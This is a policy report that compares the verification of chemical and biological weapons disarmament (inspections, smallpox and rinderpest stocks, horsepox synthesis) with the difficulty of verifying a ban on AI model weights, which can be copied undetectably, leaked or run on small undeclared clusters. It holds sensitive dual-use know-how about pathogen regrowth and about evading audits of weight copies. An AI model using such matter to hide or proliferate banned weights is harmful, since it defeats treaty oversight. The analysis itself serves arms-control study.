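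Laboratories can disagree about faint traces. In 1998 an American laboratory found breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed on its own. Iraq denied that it had ever put VX in a weapon. Laboratories in France and Switzerland tested other fragments and could not confirm the American result. Residue also reveals little about quantity. The inspectors near Aleppo found 14 large storage containers empty and took eight samples, which may show what the containers held but not how full they were or where the contents went.

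Weapons programmes also leave purchase records, many of them held by foreign suppliers. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so this was enough for nearly two centuries. Iraq could not explain the purchase, which helped force it to admit in 1995 that it had produced biological agents.

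Leaks can expose a plant that nobody suspected, but this helps only if someone acts in time. In July 1994, people in the Japanese village of Kamikuishiki complained of a foul smell near buildings owned by Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult. Police tested the soil and found a breakdown product of sarin. After a newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995, the cult got rid of most of its chemicals and disguised its sarin plant as a place of worship. Police had still not raided the plant in March, when the cult made a new batch of sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, eight months after the leak.

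Finally, a programme needs workers, who remember what they did and may one day talk. Kamel's defection exposed more of Iraq's biological programme than years of inspections had, and the OPCW learned of the Aleppo cylinders from Assad's former experts. Workers also leave written records. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports that Syria had given the OPCW about that many documents by October 2026. The Syrian evidence became available only because the government had changed. While Assad was in power, the experts risked their lives by talking, and the files stayed in government hands.

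### Challenge inspections

The convention's tool for undeclared sites is the challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the scope of the convention.

The OPCW must give the suspected state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state must start recording all vehicles that leave the site. It must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. With the minimum notice, a state could therefore keep them out of the site for five days, but it would have only about one day to remove weapons in unrecorded vehicles. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.

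Inspectors and the state negotiate access within the site, a process the convention calls managed access. The state can cover secret equipment, remove sensitive papers and limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is lawful. These rules protect legitimate military and commercial secrets, but a dishonest state could also use them to steer inspectors away from evidence of a violation.

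No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser would have to give the OPCW a location and the reasons for its suspicion, which could expose a spy or a method of surveillance. If the weapons were gone before inspectors arrived, the accused state could present the result as proof of innocence. It could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. Because nobody has used the procedure in almost thirty years, the first request would be a far more serious accusation than the drafters intended. Governments have preferred private consultations, public accusations and sanctions.

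No government had to request a challenge inspection in Syria, because the Executive Council's decision of September 2013 already let inspectors visit any site that a member state identified as involved in the country's chemical weapons programme, unless the OPCW's director-general judged the visit unwarranted. No such decision covers Sudan. Allegations that chemical weapons have been used in its civil war led to talks between governments, but in March 2026 the director-general said that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and had "no authority to act on its own initiative". The right to inspect anywhere therefore depends on another government being willing to make the accusation.

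### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is still evidence that no stockpile exists, and probability theory gives a way to calculate its strength. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has a hidden stockpile, and that a round of inspections would find such a stockpile 60% of the time. If the round finds nothing, the probability of a hidden stockpile falls to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. It falls to about 14% after a second round that finds nothing and about 6% after a third, but further rounds never bring it to zero.

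The calculation assumes that each round of inspections has an independent chance of finding the weapons. If they are buried at a site that inspectors don't know about, every round will miss them for the same reason, and later rounds add little. New kinds of evidence, such as a defector's testimony or a supplier's invoices, are then more useful than another visit to the same sites. The opposite mistake is to give failed searches no weight. Before the invasion of Iraq, American officials explained the lack of finds by saying that Iraq was good at hiding things, but by that reasoning no inspection could have counted in Iraq's favour.

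Inspectors never proved that Iraq had no chemical weapons left. Most governments accepted that it had no stockpile only after an invasion, when investigators could go anywhere and question almost anyone. In Syria, the OPCW now has much of that access with the government's consent, and the new authorities have little reason to protect Assad's secrets. But Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine in May 2026 that he doesn't expect Syria to ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration".

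## Biological agents, which reproduce and can be rebuilt from a genetic sequence

Biological weapons are physical objects, and inspectors can watch workers destroy them with fire or disinfectant, but one surviving sample can replace everything the workers destroyed. Someone could grow a tonne of bacteria from a hidden vial, whereas the 550 mustard shells that Iraq couldn't account for could not have multiplied. For some viruses, a laboratory doesn't even need a sample, because it can rebuild the virus from a genetic sequence stored on a computer. Biological agents therefore fall somewhere between a stockpile of chemicals and the weights of an AI model.

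### Why the treaty sets no quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies many quantities, such as the maximum of one tonne of the most restricted chemicals that a state may hold for research, medicine and defence against chemical attack. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such figure. Its first article bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Under both treaties, quantity is evidence of purpose.

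A fixed limit is difficult to set because lawful needs vary. A vaccine factory may grow many litres of a bacterium that a hospital laboratory keeps only in a dish. Growth is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a treaty allowed one gram of a bacterium that doubled every hour. Twenty doublings could turn that gram into about a tonne in less than a day. A real plant would take longer, since a culture stops growing when it runs out of food or space, but the limit would still restrict very little. Even if 99.9% of a culture were destroyed, about ten doublings would restore it.

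Russia nevertheless asked for threshold quantities when the treaty's parties negotiated an inspection protocol between 1995 and 2001. Other governments objected that a state could treat any threshold as permission to hold that much.

Compliance with a rule based on purpose is hard to verify. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. Laboratories can also clean up quickly, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* Daley attributes the collapse of the protocol talks in 2001 partly to disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls.

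The parties still exchange voluntary annual reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites a 2025 count in which 113 parties had submitted a report and 74 of them had restricted access to it. The public can therefore read reports from only 39 of the treaty's 189 parties, about a fifth. A working group has discussed stronger measures since 2022, and by December 2025 it had produced draft reports that recommended setting up another group.

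### Seed cultures and spare capacity

A seed culture is a small preserved sample from which a laboratory or factory grows larger amounts. Vaccine makers and brewers keep them. A military with a seed culture and a suitable factory doesn't need to keep bombs full of bacteria, because it can grow the bacteria when it expects a war.

*Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the Soviet government created in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat ran some 40 research and production sites. It kept six of its plants mothballed but ready for large-scale production if the country mobilised for total war.

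One of the six was at Stepnogorsk, on the Kazakh steppe, and specialised in anthrax. Construction began in 1982 behind a civilian biotechnology plant, which supplied heat and electricity and served as cover. By 1991 the site had 25 buildings and about 800 staff. Estimates of how much anthrax agent it could have produced in wartime run to about 300 tonnes in less than a year, but the war never came and the plant never ran at full capacity.

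In the 1980s, the Stepnogorsk plant held much less anthrax than it could make, so its buildings were better evidence of a weapons program than its stock. One building contained a steel chamber for testing biological munitions on animals, which would have been hard to explain as vaccine research. Eliminating the threat meant removing capacity more than stock. In 2006, the US Department of Defense dismantled the main production building and the laboratory building with the chamber, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*.

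Demolishing a weapons facility doesn't prove that nobody kept a seed culture, which would fit in a pocket. Even a government may not know what its own staff have kept. President Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin weapons in 1970, but in 1975 Senate investigators learned that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory. That toxin couldn't reproduce, but a similar sample of a live agent could be grown into a new stockpile.

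A state that deleted all but one copy of a banned AI model, and kept its data centres running lawful models, would have almost no stock but a great deal of capacity, much as the Soviet Union did with Stepnogorsk.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Vaccination stopped its natural spread in 1977. The following year a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that came from a university laboratory in her building, though experts still dispute how it reached her. After that, laboratory samples were the main remaining danger.

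About 75 laboratories held the smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. The World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded them to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only two collections officially remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994 and is now at VECTOR, a research centre near Novosibirsk. Bozheyeva and colleagues list VECTOR among the leading sites of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme, and smallpox among the agents that the Soviet military tested on an island in the Aral Sea.

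The smallpox rules are stricter than the Biological Weapons Convention. A laboratory anywhere else may not work with the live virus, however peaceful its purpose, and the two custodians need WHO's permission for each project. WHO inspects both sites every two years. (A similar arrangement, sealed custody in a few places, is one option for AI models.)

The arrangement has survived the United States' withdrawal from WHO, which was completed on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In a letter released by Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026), senators warned that leaving would increase biosafety risks, since WHO sets the standards for both collections. WHO's inspectors still visited Atlanta that spring, and WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing requiring immediate correction. They had visited VECTOR the previous November, according to WHO's *Biosafety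 inspection reports*.

These inspections cover the safety and security of the two known collections. Nobody searches the rest of either country for other samples, and in 2014 some turned up by accident. Pink Sheet's *Smallpox Discovery Prompts FDA Action Plan; Move To White Oak Unchanged* describes how a US Food and Drug Administration scientist found boxes of old vials while taking inventory of a cold-storage area in Maryland before a move. Sixteen were labelled variola or looked as though they might contain it. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that six contained variola, all of it still viable. The vials dated from the 1950s, so the virus had lasted about sixty years without anyone looking after it. One of the strains was previously unknown.

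The United States had been one of the two official custodians for decades and had no reason to hide the vials. Its declaration was wrong because someone had forgotten a box. CDC sequenced the virus and then destroyed the vials in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

### The postponed destruction

Governments originally meant the two collections to be temporary. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set their destruction for June 1999. In 1999 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission again, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003). In 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but put off choosing a date for three years; the United States had asked for five. According to KFF, a health policy organisation, reports from that meeting described a split between "destructionists",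 including a group of countries led by Iran, and "retentionists", led by the United States and Russia.

People who want to keep the remaining stocks of smallpox virus argue that scientists need live virus to develop tests, vaccines and drugs in case the disease returns. Their opponents answer that scientists already have the complete genetic sequence, and that live virus could escape from any freezer that holds it. Asher notes that a 2010 review for WHO found no essential public health purpose for the stocks. In 2018, most of WHO's advisers thought that developing new vaccines no longer required live virus, beyond studies already approved. Most thought that developing antiviral drugs still did, and they disagreed about diagnostic tests.

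The advisers particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, the first approved treatment. American regulators approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021. In November 2024 the advisers recommended developing more drugs, as WHO reported to the 2025 Assembly. They had a medical reason, since the related virus mpox had become resistant to tecovirimat in a few patients. But researchers can always find another useful drug to develop, so "until the research is finished" is a weak deadline.

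At a meeting of WHO's executive board in January 2024, the United States said that the virus stocks should not be destroyed until the world was ready for an outbreak and the virus was no longer needed for research. Thailand repeated its long-standing view that the stocks should be destroyed, and said that the countries keeping them should pay for cheap vaccines for developing countries. WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024) records both statements.

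The first agreed date for destroying the smallpox virus passed 27 years ago. The Assembly most recently endorsed keeping the virus in May 2024, with a review in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. People's Health Movement (2026) lists no separate smallpox item on the agenda for the May 2026 Assembly.

### How horsepox changed the argument

A virus is little more than a set of genetic instructions in a protective coat. Its sequence, the order of the chemical letters in those instructions, describes it almost completely. Scientists published the first full variola sequence in the early 1990s, partly so that governments could destroy the samples without losing the information. The sequence has about 186,000 letters and, at two bits per letter, fits in 47 kilobytes, about one twenty-millionth the size of a one-terabyte AI model.

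A genetic sequence was only a record until laboratories learned to build viruses from synthetic DNA. In 2015, an expert group told WHO that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016), the group expected that recreating variola, the smallpox virus, would become easier and cheaper, and might become possible in small laboratories without adequate safety measures.

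David Evans, a Canadian virologist, and his team recreated horsepox, a relative of variola that no longer circulates, while working on a safer smallpox vaccine. They published the work in January 2018. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a reported cost of $100,000 and quotes another virologist, Gerd Sutter, as saying, "If it's possible with horsepox, it's possible with smallpox." Koblentz's *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) calls the result a step towards the return of smallpox as a global threat.

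DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) were less alarmed in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*. They concluded that such work was technically difficult and would remain so after publication, which limited who could misuse it. Their assessment is less reassuring now, because it is nine years old and the 2015 group expected the technique to get easier.

Both sides in the smallpox debate could use the result. If someone can rebuild variola, destroying the last samples no longer guarantees that the virus is gone, so retentionists can argue that the world needs better drugs, tested on live virus. Destructionists can reply that if scientists can rebuild the virus when they need it, they have less reason to keep samples. The first argument has had more influence. In 2016 the Assembly cited synthetic biology when it asked WHO's advisers to reconsider what research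 needed live virus.

WHO also tightened its rules on variola DNA. The rules prohibit any attempt to produce live virus from DNA, and no laboratory outside the two official ones may hold more than 20% of the genome. This limit applies to the share of the genome held, regardless of the number of copies. It covers only physical DNA, since anyone can obtain the whole sequence as text. In the 2024 board debate, Russia called for measures against illegal use of the published sequences, but no government can recall those sequences, just as a developer can't recall an open-weight model.

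Companies that make DNA to order have some of the remaining control. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a consortium whose members voluntarily screen customers and orders. These companies have roughly the same role as chip makers in the proposed AI treaty, because they supply something physical that people need in order to use the information.

Restricting sequences altogether would hinder work on tests and vaccines. In 2020 a laboratory in one country rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before that country had reported a case, which WHO's advisers cited as an example of how synthetic biology can speed up such work. Genetic information can also come from human remains. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) describes smallpox DNA from two people buried in Chile about 500 years ago. Such DNA can't infect anyone, and recreating the virus would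 take deliberate laboratory work.

### Rinderpest, from samples to files

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, is the only other disease people have eradicated. International bodies declared it gone in 2011, but thousands of samples remained in 40 laboratories across 36 countries, according to the BBC's *Largest world stock of animal-killing virus destroyed by UK lab*. The UN's food agency and the World Organisation for Animal Health approved a few secure laboratories and encouraged everyone else to destroy their samples or send them there.

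Many laboratories were reluctant to destroy a historical record. Lab News' *A very positive destruction* explains that the animal health organisation therefore offered to support sequencing the samples, on condition that the laboratories then destroyed them. The Pirbright Institute in England, which had the largest collection, led this "sequence and destroy" project and finished destroying its archive in June 2019. *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019) puts the total at more than 2,500 samples. The project exempted a minimal number of reference samples, according to Feedstuffs, a farming publication.

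In one round in February 2018, Pirbright Institute staff destroyed 286 vials of rinderpest virus that represented only 24 isolates (viruses taken from particular outbreaks or animals), or about 12 vials for each. Over the whole project, they sequenced nearly 200 samples and destroyed more than 3,000 vials, according to the institute's *Rinderpest destruction what happens next*. They had to find every vial to remove the danger, even though one sequence per isolate was enough to preserve the information.

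Whether the project made the world safer depends on the danger in question. Michael Baron, who helped lead it, considered an accidental escape from a laboratory the biggest risk. Replacing vials with sequence files removes that risk wherever it is done, because a file can't infect a cow. It does much less to stop someone from bringing the virus back deliberately, since that person now has a well-documented archive to work from.

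### How far the likeness to weights goes

An AI model resembles a virus in that one surviving copy is enough to make more. An old backup is therefore more like the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland than like any missing artillery shell. Nobody was hiding the vials, but they were on no inventory and still contained viable virus.

Turning a biological sample into a weapon is much harder than running a model, however. The Soviet Union already had anthrax cultures, experienced scientists and an older weapons plant when it started building Stepnogorsk in 1982. Even with specialists and equipment moved from the older site, the team there took until 1988 to develop the country's deadliest anthrax agent. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later released sarin in Tokyo, sprayed anthrax from a building in the city in 1993 and made nobody ill. It had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Such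 work requires some tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't get just by reading. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs suitable chips and some engineering skill to run it, but many lawful businesses have both.

Living samples are also harder to preserve than files. Asher notes that the smallpox in Atlanta and Novosibirsk would be infectious only if someone thawed it correctly. A failed freezer can ruin a collection. Viruses and bacteria can also mutate as they multiply, so a culture may gradually lose the property that made it dangerous. A disk can fail too, but its owner can keep exact copies in several countries and use a hash to check that they haven't changed.

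Pathogens are more dangerous than weights in one respect. An escaped virus can spread from person to person without anyone's help, while weights on a disk do nothing until a computer runs them. A stored genetic sequence can't spread this way either, so Pirbright could treat its sequences as the safe part of the archive and burn the rest. A model has no comparable safe form, because inspectors who kept a complete copy of its weights as a historical record would be keeping the banned model itself.

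## How model weights are copied, and why copies cannot be counted like tonnes

The size of a model's file depends on how many weights the model has (developers usually call them parameters) and how many bits the computer uses to store each one. A byte is eight bits, so:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte. A common type of data-centre link carries 10 gigabits, or 1.25 gigabytes, per second. At full speed it would move the terabyte in a little over 13 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 22 hours.

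Developers can shrink a model's file by rounding each weight to fewer bits, usually at some loss of quality. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter.

In early November Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with further training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives it the same 2.8 trillion parameters, so its file should be about as large as K3's if Moonshot stored it the same way, and 2.8 terabytes if every parameter takes 8 bits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026), and uses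 a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit storage.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, largest version (2023) | 65 billion | 16 | 0.13 TB | 2 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 4 to 8 | 0.8 to 1.6 TB | 11 to 21 minutes |
| Kimi K3, as published | 2.8 trillion | about 4.5 | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, if stored at 8 bits | 2.8 trillion | 8 | 2.8 TB | 37 minutes |
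| Kimi K3.1 Pro, if stored at 16 bits | 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes |

Kimi K3 has more than forty times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA, but anyone with a fast internet connection can still download it in an afternoon.

### Where the copies come from

Most copies of a model come from ordinary work, starting with training. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and needs 100 of them to hold one copy of the weights. It can run 100 copies at once, give each different examples, and combine their corrections after every step so that the copies stay identical. The developer also saves checkpoints, and saving one every two hours during a sixty-day training run produces 720. It will probably delete most of them, but one from the last week may be almost as capable as the finished model.

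Storage systems then make copies that nobody asked for individually. A backup program may copy a whole disk every night. Large storage services also protect files against disk failure, sometimes by cutting a file into ten pieces and calculating four extra ones, so that any ten of the fourteen can restore the file. No single disk then holds the whole model, and it isn't obvious how many copies an inspector should record, as it would be with ton containers of a chemical agent. Conversely, if two employees save the same file, the storage system may detect that the files are identical and keep the data only once, so two entries in a directory correspond to one copy on disk.

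Once the model is in use, the number of copies depends on demand, because each group of chips that answers customers' questions holds the weights in its memory. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is about 460 million tokens a second. If one copy could handle 100,000 tokens a second, which is only a guess, Fireworks would have about 4,600 copies of various models in memory at once. The number would change during the day as the company started and stopped servers.

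Companies also keep weights in several countries, because customers want quick answers or have to process their data locally. Some customers run a model on their own machines under contract. Other companies can set up services using an open-weight model without the developer's help. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison noted that seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

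Checking for violations could itself add copies. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to verify rules on training. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep intermediate checkpoints as evidence. Inspectors could use these records to establish how a developer had trained a model. If governments later banned that model, the developer would have to find and delete the records too.

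### Why an audit would not notice a missing copy

A thief can steal a model by copying its files, which leaves the originals in place with the same size and hash. The owner can go on using the model and may never learn of the theft. An inspector who counts the files before and after will get the same number, whereas a count of mustard shells in a bunker would show that one had been stolen.

A terabyte leaving a building can show up in network records, and a company that watches its connections closely may catch the transfer. Shavit's statement that the weights of a model trained in violation of a rule can be copied undetectably is therefore a little too strong as a general claim. But network records describe a past event, and the company has to have kept them. An inspector who arrives a year later can't tell from the remaining files whether the weights were copied, whereas an inspector at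 a chemical depot could still count the shells.

The problem is worse if the owner is the one cheating, as it would be in a dispute between two governments. Barnett points out that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract weights from its own secure hardware. The developer could also have made a hidden copy before monitoring began. The inspectors' records might then be complete and accurate from their first day and still miss the copy.

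The material balance that inspectors used in Iraq does not work for model weights, because it relies on a tonne of agent never becoming two tonnes. Inspectors can also check a claim about mustard agent against purchases of its ingredients, but copying weights takes only disk space and a little electricity, which every business buys.

Nuclear material is easier to track than model weights. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining material fit for a weapon is the hardest step in making one. Both metals are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. The hardest step in making a model is training it, and that step is over by the time the weights exist. Even for nuclear material, Baker found that an early inspection system built around accounts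 of declared sites repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities.

An error in the accounts also has different consequences for a model. If Iraq's figures for chemical agent were uncertain by 320 tonnes, inspectors had a rough upper limit on how much could be hidden, and they could judge how serious that amount was. If the number of copies of a model were uncertain by five, that limit would help inspectors little, because one hidden copy would be enough to defeat the ban and four more would make little difference.

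### What is left after almost everything is gone

Suppose a state destroys 99% of its 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent. The remaining 10 tonnes would fill about 1,900 American 155 mm artillery shells, compared with nearly 190,000 before. The state could still kill many people, but it could no longer use mustard agent on the same scale. If a company deletes 999 of its 1,000 copies of a model, it still has the whole model, even though it has deleted a larger share than the state destroyed.

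The company could also replace the deleted copies quickly. If each copy is used to make another, the number doubles every round, so ten rounds turn one copy into 1,024. At 800 seconds a round, that takes about 2.2 hours. A bacterial culture needs about the same number of doublings to recover from a 99.9% loss, but it also needs food and a fermenter.

Probability makes the difference plainer. Let each of *n* copies have a chance *p* of surviving an attempt to delete it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is:

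1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 copies and a deletion process that works 99.9% of the time, *p* is 0.001 and the chance that at least one copy survives is about 63%, so the company would probably still have the model. To reduce that chance to 1%, each deletion would have to succeed about 99.999% of the time. A chemical plant that destroyed 99.9% of a 1,000-tonne stock would leave one tonne, which most governments would consider a success.

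The chances aren't independent, because one command may delete hundreds of copies on the same system. The danger is therefore concentrated in places the company has forgotten or doesn't control, such as an old backup or a former contractor's disk. A company with a few well-organised systems may do much better than the formula suggests, but a good record of deleting known copies is little evidence that no unknown ones remain. Proving that even the known copies have been deleted is a separate problem.

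### Leaks

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access, but about a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. Each downloader could therefore become a new source, and there was no central server that Meta could ask to have shut down.

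Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the files. Within days a programmer had made the smallest version run on a laptop. That version has about seven billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. Researchers at Stanford University used the same version to train a derivative called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written, and they put the cost at under $600. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to criticise its safeguards, and in July Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

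The original LLaMA is still easy to find. More than three and a half years after the leak, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) links to a page for the largest version under an account that isn't Meta's, in a timeline of open models for a Harvard class.

Meta approved each recipient of LLaMA, but that wasn't enough to keep control, since one leak put the files within everyone's reach. The case can't show how well a determined government would do at tracking down copies, because LLaMA was never dangerous enough for governments to consider banning it, and Meta had little reason to pursue every copy once it had decided to publish Llama 2.

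In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, rather than demanding the model's removal. In July 2024 the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, appeared online a day before Meta's planned free release, so the leak mattered little.

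All three leaks became known because somebody posted the files publicly. A government or company that stole weights for its own use would want to keep the theft secret, so the public record can't show how often such thefts happen.

### Public release

The weights of many models are published, so no leak is needed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. Mozilla favours open models, but its estimate is close to Raschka's. If both are roughly right, a government that wanted to ban a dangerous ability would have only a few months after it first appeared in a closed model before someone published a model with similar abilities.

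*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can't recall published weights but can stop a service that only answers queries. Users of such a service still keep the answers they have already received. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for less than two weeks before it published the weights. During that time a government could have dealt with one company, but afterwards it would have had to find everyone who had downloaded the weights.

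Download figures give only a vague idea of how many people that is. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a Hugging Face page for an earlier family of models, shows about 220,000 downloads for one version and 96,300 for another. DEV.co's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4* lists 154,000 downloads in 30 days for NVIDIA's compressed version of DeepSeek's model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, not surviving copies. These may be small files that accompany the weights, so an automatic test that runs every hour can add many downloads without adding a lasting copy. But a company may also download a model once and install it on a thousand servers, and people delete files, pass them on, and download from other sites. The true number of copies could be much lower or much higher than the published figure.

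Derivative models make the count even less certain. Another group has published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which stores Kimi K3 at roughly 2.5 bits per parameter. If that average holds for the whole file, it takes up about 0.9 terabytes. It keeps much of what the original learned, but its hash differs from that of Moonshot's file, so a search for exact copies would miss it. Its makers ask for donations because large files are expensive to host. That cost puts some limit on public copies, but it matters much less to a state that wants to hide one disk.

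Licences could help a government find some of the holders. According to Willison, the Kimi K3 licence requires a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Moonshot should know its largest commercial hosts, then, but it has no similar list of private users or small firms. Lambert also notes that many licence terms for open models have never been tested in court.

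### Copies need chips

A model on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, so the number of files matters much less than the number of chips available to run them. A company with 8,000 chips that needs eight for each running copy can run 1,000 copies at once, whether it has one file or a thousand. If it has no suitable chips, even a thousand files are of little immediate use.

Large models need substantial hardware. Dell's Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as suitable for the model. The server's eight chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the 1.56-terabyte file and some working data. A good gaming card has about 32 gigabytes, so it would take 49 of them just to hold the weights. Shavit wrote in 2023 that people would be able to run a dangerous model on consumer chips. That is harder today for the largest models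 at normal speeds, although smaller and more compressed models keep improving.

Inspectors can count chips, but monitoring is only useful if it covers fairly small clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. Kimi K3 as published is too big to fit in that memory, but the 2.5-bit version would fit, so someone could run it on a cluster that states would not have to declare. Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

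A cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, and each of those takes roughly two operations, so the cluster could produce at most about 77,000 tokens a second. Real systems produce far fewer because the chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Even a tenth of that maximum would be as much text as several thousand people could type in the same time.

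The protection offered by the shortage of chips therefore depends on how the model is used. A company serving millions of customers with a banned model would need large data centres, which are hard to hide. So would a state using thousands of copies to speed up its AI research. A small group that needed a model's help with one attack might need only a single server for a few days, which it could rent from a business that did not know what was running on it.

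## What a declaration of banned models could contain

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state declares its chemical weapons by tonnage, number of munitions and location. The drafters of a treaty banning AI models would first have to decide what one entry in a declaration stands for. It could be a single copy of a model, a model regardless of how many copies exist, a model together with its derivatives, or a machine that can run a banned model. That choice would determine what inspectors can check and how quickly the declaration goes out of date.

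### Declaring each copy

A declaration of copies would list each file with its building, device, size, hash and date. Inspectors could pick entries and confirm that the files are at the listed locations. They could also pick disks and search them for undeclared weights. Only this second check could reveal a hidden copy, and it would probably miss one. If a company has 10,000 disks and inspectors search 100 at random, they have a 1% chance of finding a copy kept on one disk.

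Some developers have already agreed to keep a list of this kind. In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help developers comply with its AI Act. In the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to keeping a secure internal register of the devices and locations where they store a model's weights. The commitment covers only unpublished weights, and a signatory may substitute another measure that gives the same protection. The register is meant to prevent theft, so it stays inside the company. Inspectors could still use it as a starting point, and a company that keeps one couldn't plausibly claim not to know where its weights are.

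A declaration that listed every copy of a banned model would be wrong by the next morning, after a night of backups and server changes. Inspectors who found an unlisted copy couldn't tell whether it was a violation or a routine backup. An unlisted mustard gas shell is much stronger evidence of a violation, because routine operations don't produce new shells. Drafters could reduce the problem by listing permitted devices instead of copies and treating a copy on any other device as a violation.

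### Declaring each model

A declaration would list each banned model once, however many copies exist. Each entry could give the developer, the number of parameters, the computation used in training, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and hashes of the final weights and of each checkpoint.

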